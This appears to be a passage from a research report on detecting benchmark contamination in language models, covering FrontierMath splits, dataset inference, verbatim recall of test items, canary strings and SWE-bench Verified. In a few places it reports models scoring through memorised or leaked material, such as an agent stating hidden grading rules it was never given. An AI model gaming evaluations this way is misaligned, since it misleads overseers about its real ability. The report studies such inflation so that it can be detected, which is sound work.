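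By the time GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI had all 290 non-public questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It also had 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the harder Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. The table combines that report's results for GPT-5.4 Pro with the GPT-5.2 Pro results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The last column gives the smallest gap that a test with a 5% false-positive rate would have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming accuracy near 50%.

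| Model and tier | Solved, solutions disclosed | Solved, solutions withheld | Gap, in points | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | −30 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 | −32 | 36 |

Epoch AI reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps between disclosed and withheld problems is statistically significant. For Tiers 1–3, this is only weak evidence against an effect. The one-sided p-value is about 0.09, and if access to the solutions had raised the score by ten points, a test of this size would have had only about a 37% chance of detecting it. The problems also may not have been split at random. Epoch AI was still finalising the withheld set when OpenAI already had the other problems, so the withheld ones may be systematically easier or harder.

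For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI saw "no evidence of over-fitting" because the model did better on the withheld problems. But if the two groups were equally hard, a difference that large, in either direction, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The withheld Tier 4 problems are probably easier for these models, which could hide an advantage on the disclosed ones. Epoch AI could check this by looking at models from other companies, which never had the solutions. If those models show the same difference, it comes from how hard the problems are and not from access to the solutions.

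Comparing scores from different evaluators would not show whether a model was trained on evaluation data either. Epoch AI's results for OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini differed from OpenAI's own, but Epoch AI lists several innocent explanations, including more computing power and a different selection of problems.

Errors in the benchmark add further uncertainty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The comparisons in the table used the old version. If errors were more common in one group than in the other, they could have created or hidden a gap in scores.

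### Larger random splits

Some newer benchmarks withhold enough items for a more useful comparison. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 1,000 tasks that require software tools into 500 public and 500 private ones. At a pass rate of 70%, a gap of about 7 points is detectable. Across 20 models, public scores ranged from 0.8 points below the private ones to 9.6 points above them. Bandi and colleagues treat a large gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof. All the models share one split, as in *AusClinBench*, so a gap much larger than the other models' is more suspicious than one that is merely positive.

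*GIM* (2026) found no such outlier among 47 model configurations. Ability estimates from its public and private tasks correlated at about 0.97. This is evidence against a large advantage for any one model, but a correlation would not reveal inflation shared by all the models.

*NitiBench+*, which tests knowledge of Thai law, matched its public and withheld questions before release and tested 13 existing models on both. The models ranked nearly the same on the two sets, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, which provides a baseline for later models. If a new model scores far higher on the public questions than on the withheld ones, the gap alone cannot establish that it "has seen" the public questions, although *NitiBench+* draws that conclusion.

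### Gaps without exposure, and exposure without gaps

A developer can inflate a public score without training on any test items. If it builds many versions of a model and releases the one with the best public score, that version was probably lucky on those questions and will probably do worse on withheld ones. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest this may explain the inflated scores at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks thousands of models and whose scores developers often use to choose settings.

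Other kinds of inflation raise both scores and so leave no gap between them. A developer might train on thousands of imitations of the benchmark's questions, or the model might find answers online during the test. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve a particular Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Withholding a problem does not prevent such a shortcut. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and consider a private test set a remedy for only one.

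Exposure can also leave the score unchanged. The Hubble models trained on reworded MMLU questions still did no better than guessing on the originals, so a score comparison would not have detected the exposure. Even when exposure raises scores, the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much a model has memorised. Haimes and colleagues compared their estimates of score inflation with an earlier test in which models had to fill in a missing answer option from TruthfulQA word for word. Mistral 7B succeeded most often, at 15%, but its estimated inflation was only 8.5 points. ChatGPT succeeded 10% of the time, and the estimate for GPT-3.5 was 13.1 points. The comparison covered only one other model, GPT-4, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

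A gap also becomes harder to find as models approach a perfect score. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that by September 2026, models had solved every Tier 4 problem in FrontierMath at least once. Suppose a model solved all 28 disclosed problems in the original Tier 4 and 18 of the 20 withheld ones. If the problems had been split at random, both failures would fall in the withheld group about 17% of the time, even if the model had never trained on any of the problems.

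## Audits of released models

Most public benchmarks have no withheld items or secret random signal, so an auditor of a released model usually has only the published files. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tested three detection methods under these conditions on 25 open models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters. They knew which datasets each developer had trained on. Of the methods' 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct.

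### Three methods, 335 verdicts

Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may train models on, and a test split for grading. Zarzecki and colleagues checked whether each method could identify which splits a model had trained on. A positive result on a training split does not imply wrongdoing, but a method that cannot detect a training split the model has used is unlikely to detect a leaked test split.

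The first method was dataset inference, which compares the suspect texts with unseen ones. The second creates its own unseen texts. The auditor fine-tunes a language model on some of the suspect texts and has it write new endings for the others. Two classifiers then try to tell the real endings from the synthetic ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the scores help, the suspect model has probably trained on the real endings. The third method was CoDeC. The researchers treated a CoDeC score above 80% as "trained", a score below 60% as "not trained" and anything in between as undecided, which counts as a failure here:

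| Models and data | Dataset inference | Synthetic references | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, two benchmarks | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, three fine-tuning datasets | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total correct | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

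Most of the splits were clean, so always answering "not trained" would have been right 220 times out of 335, more often than the three methods together.

Dataset inference did best on the Pile, where the researchers had about 2,000 texts per set and unseen texts from the same source. It made only four mistakes, all misses on web pages from Common Crawl, one for each size of Pythia. The p-values there were 0.95 to 1.00, so the scores differed in the wrong direction, if at all, and more texts would probably not have helped.

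Dataset inference did worse on OLMo 2, whose developers had used the training split of GSM8K but not those of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. It flagged all three splits in the models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, so six of its nine positive results were wrong. It also flagged the data for the last training stage of PLLuM, a family of Polish models, in all 11 versions, although eight had not trained on it.

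Across the trial, dataset inference flagged 23 of the 48 training splits that models had trained on and 14 of the 24 that they had not trained on. It never flagged a test or validation split. Its results therefore depended at least as much on whether a split was a training split as on whether the model had trained on it.

### Invalid comparisons and weak tests

Of dataset inference's 39 mistakes, 14 were false positives and 25 were misses, and the two kinds have different remedies. More texts would not remove the false positives, which came from invalid comparisons, probably because the training and test splits differed in difficulty or style.

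Many of the misses probably occurred because the tests had too little statistical power. Dataset inference missed the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, in all seven medical models. It also missed 11 of 12 cases in which PLLuM models had trained on two instruction datasets. Those comparisons used only about 1,150 to 1,600 texts per set.

With synthetic references and 2,000 texts, the method detected none of the 16 Pile sets that the models had trained on, and it wrongly flagged the unseen Hacker News texts as training data for all four models. The text-only classifier could identify the synthetic endings with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Zarzecki and colleagues then used endings from a generator trained on nearly the full Pile subsets. The text-only AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the false positives disappeared. The method detected seven of the 16 exposed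 sets but still lacked the power to detect the other nine. Correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

CoDeC gave nearly the same score to seen and unseen texts from the same source. For Common Crawl, it gave scores of 86% to 88% to texts that the Pythia models had trained on and 84% to 86% to texts they had not. For OLMo 2 7B, it even flagged the GSM8K test split, which the model had not trained on, but not the training split, which it had. Like CoDeC's developers, Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare models.

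The researchers also tested Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, whose developers have not fully disclosed the training data. Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K's training split. It also had lower CoDeC scores, and they infer that Google probably did not train it on that split. All the models received the same texts, so a difference between the splits cannot by itself explain why Gemma stood out. But dataset inference missed about half of the exposed sets in the main trial, so a negative result is only weak evidence that a model was not trained on the data.

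### Testing many models at once

An average run of dataset inference took about 12 minutes, so auditors can easily test many models on many benchmarks. If an auditor tests 20 clean models on ten benchmarks at a 5% false-positive rate, about ten of the 200 results will be false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no false positives is about 1 in 28,500.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests and a threshold of 0.05, the auditor accuses a developer only if the p-value is at or below 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The chance of making any false accusation is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

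The stricter threshold requires about three times as many items per audit, because the expected shift has to be 4.32 standard errors instead of 2.486 for 80% power. With an efficacy of 0.5 and a tenth of the benchmark exposed, the auditor needs about 7,470 items instead of 2,470. An auditor who calculates p-values by ranking also needs at least 3,999 shuffles or reference documents to reach that threshold. Controlling the false discovery rate instead reduces power less, but allows some of the accusations to be false.

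Neither correction helps if the comparison is invalid, because both require each test's p-value to be valid. Tests of different models on one benchmark usually share the same reference texts, so if those texts match the benchmark poorly, every model can look contaminated. All 14 false positives from dataset inference involved three training splits: MMLU, DROP and the Polish data. An auditor also has to report every test, because ten accusations from 200 tests are much weaker evidence than ten from ten.

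### Verbatim recall

Long exact reproduction of evaluation data is the strongest evidence an auditor can get from a released model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a systematic search for such evidence in four open base models, which have had no instruction training.

The researchers behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Base models often continue with more questions in the same format. Some of these turned out to be other questions from the same test set, although they had not appeared anywhere in the input. The researchers counted an item only if the complete question, any options or context and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capital letters and spacing. These are the results for five of the 20 benchmarks:

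| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (word meaning) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

ERNIE and MiMo both reproduced a HumanEval problem with its original typo, "examble". In one run, ERNIE continued through OpenBookQA in the order of the test file, and 14 of the next 15 questions matched completely. This suggests the training data contained the file or a copy in the same order.

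The WinoGrande matches are not evidence of contamination. A model given one sentence of a WinoGrande pair can often produce the other by changing a word, and all four models did so at about the same rate.

A single recited item proves only that the model trained on that item or a copy of it. Counting the recited items gives a minimum for the fraction of the benchmark the model was exposed to, which is hard to get from statistical tests. For ERNIE, this minimum is 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The true fraction can be higher, so a count of zero does not show that a benchmark is clean. The count also depends on the matching rule. On HumanEval+, which uses the same problems, only 6.1% of items matched, probably because its reference solutions are different.

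Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) reports that the model has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 33.5 trillion tokens, so this evidence comes from a much larger model than most controlled experiments have used. Baidu calls it "a clean research baseline" because it has had no further training. However, researchers who use it to compare training methods on GSM8K would start from a model that can recite 80% of the test.

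### Recall and inflated scores

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* estimates how much the scores depended on recited items by marking every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average then falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's falls only from 78.0 to 76.5. But this method assumes that the model could not have solved any of the recited questions by itself.

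ERNIE's published scores were also high on the items it did not recite. On GSM8K it got about 86% of these right, compared with 92% of the recited ones. On OpenBookQA the figures were 97% and 99%, and on HumanEval it solved all six of the problems it had not recited. ERNIE may have been able to solve most of the questions without training on them, or its developers may have trained it on the other items too, and the recitations are not enough to tell which.

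An auditor also has to rule out predictable text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that researchers had filtered out of the training data but models could still complete, including a run of dates, part of the alphabet and a list of US presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment on OLMo 2 1B with 25-token prompts and completions. Many of the passages the model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate.

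Failure to recite is even weaker evidence that a model wasn't trained on the data when it is a chat model rather than a base model. *KMMMU* (2026) gave three frontier models the first 35% of long Korean exam questions and asked for the rest, but the models usually did not attempt a faithful continuation. Recall can also be partial. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, DeepSeek-R1 reconstructed large parts of MMLU questions but never reproduced one word for word.

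### Canary strings

The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, contain a random code, called a canary, so that developers can find and remove those files. A code of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model has practically no chance of guessing it. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have all reproduced the BIG-bench canary.

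This proves that their training data contained the code, but not that it contained the test questions. Blog posts about evaluations also include the code, and some other benchmarks have copied it. Google filters its training data by removing text that contains benchmark questions, not by searching for canaries. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore reproduce the code even if Google had removed every BIG-bench question. The post calls this kind of filter weaker because it misses benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagrees, because the filter can also catch questions on pages without a canary.

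Recall of the tasks themselves is better evidence. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test in which GPT-4-base recalled large portions of the code for several of the 19 benchmark tasks tried, including a set of simple arithmetic problems.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI said it no longer reported scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and faulty tasks. Software engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for instance, required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

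A model that passes such a test may have used information from its training data. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One task involved Django, a web framework, and required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task didn't state. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when Django had introduced it. But Django's public release notes contain this information, so the model could have learned it without training on the benchmark.

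In OpenAI's recitation test of three other models, GPT-5 could change its prompts after each reply, and a judge model rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published, but some are more convincing than others. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the fix down to the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines and the comment above them, but those lines were in the public code before the fix deleted them, so the model could have learned them from an old copy of the project.

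Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of recall in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each problem to a model piece by piece and looked for correct details in its output that were not yet in the prompt. For every model, they found such details on more than 65% of the tasks. These include names of affected files and functions, which a model might infer from knowing the project. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

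Chen and colleagues also tested whether familiarity raised scores. They reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, and rearranged and rewrote code without changing how it worked. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. The same changes did not lower success on tasks created after the models' release, so they do not seem to make tasks harder in general. The drop is evidence that the original scores were inflated, but some of the inflation may come from familiarity with popular projects, which does not require training on the benchmark.

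Hidden grading rules can provide similar evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a judge model to look for correct grading rules that an AI agent stated without having received them. The paper reports candidate cases on 9 of 63 programming tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on one for the earlier Kimi K3. In one music task, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test used. A model could guess some of these rules from general knowledge, but the comparison with the earlier version makes it less likely that guessing explains them all.

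OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same search had found fewer and weaker cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But in a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### What developers report

Developers can compare a benchmark with their training data directly. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that anyone who publishes scores on a public test should also publish either the training data or statistics on its overlap with the test. The paper compares such reporting to statisticians' practice of reporting confidence intervals with their results.

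Some developers instead report screening for memorisation. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe checking three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and leaving flagged problems out of the headline scores. Memorised problems that show no such signs still count towards those scores. The flagged problems may also be easier or harder than the rest, so two models' scores are comparable only if they cover the same problems.

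*SWE Atlas* compares successful solutions with the original human-written code and finds no sign that models copied it. As the paper acknowledges, this does not rule out contamination, because a model can use what it remembers about a solution and still write different code.

Outsiders can check a developer's account only if they can inspect the training data, as they did with Soofi S.
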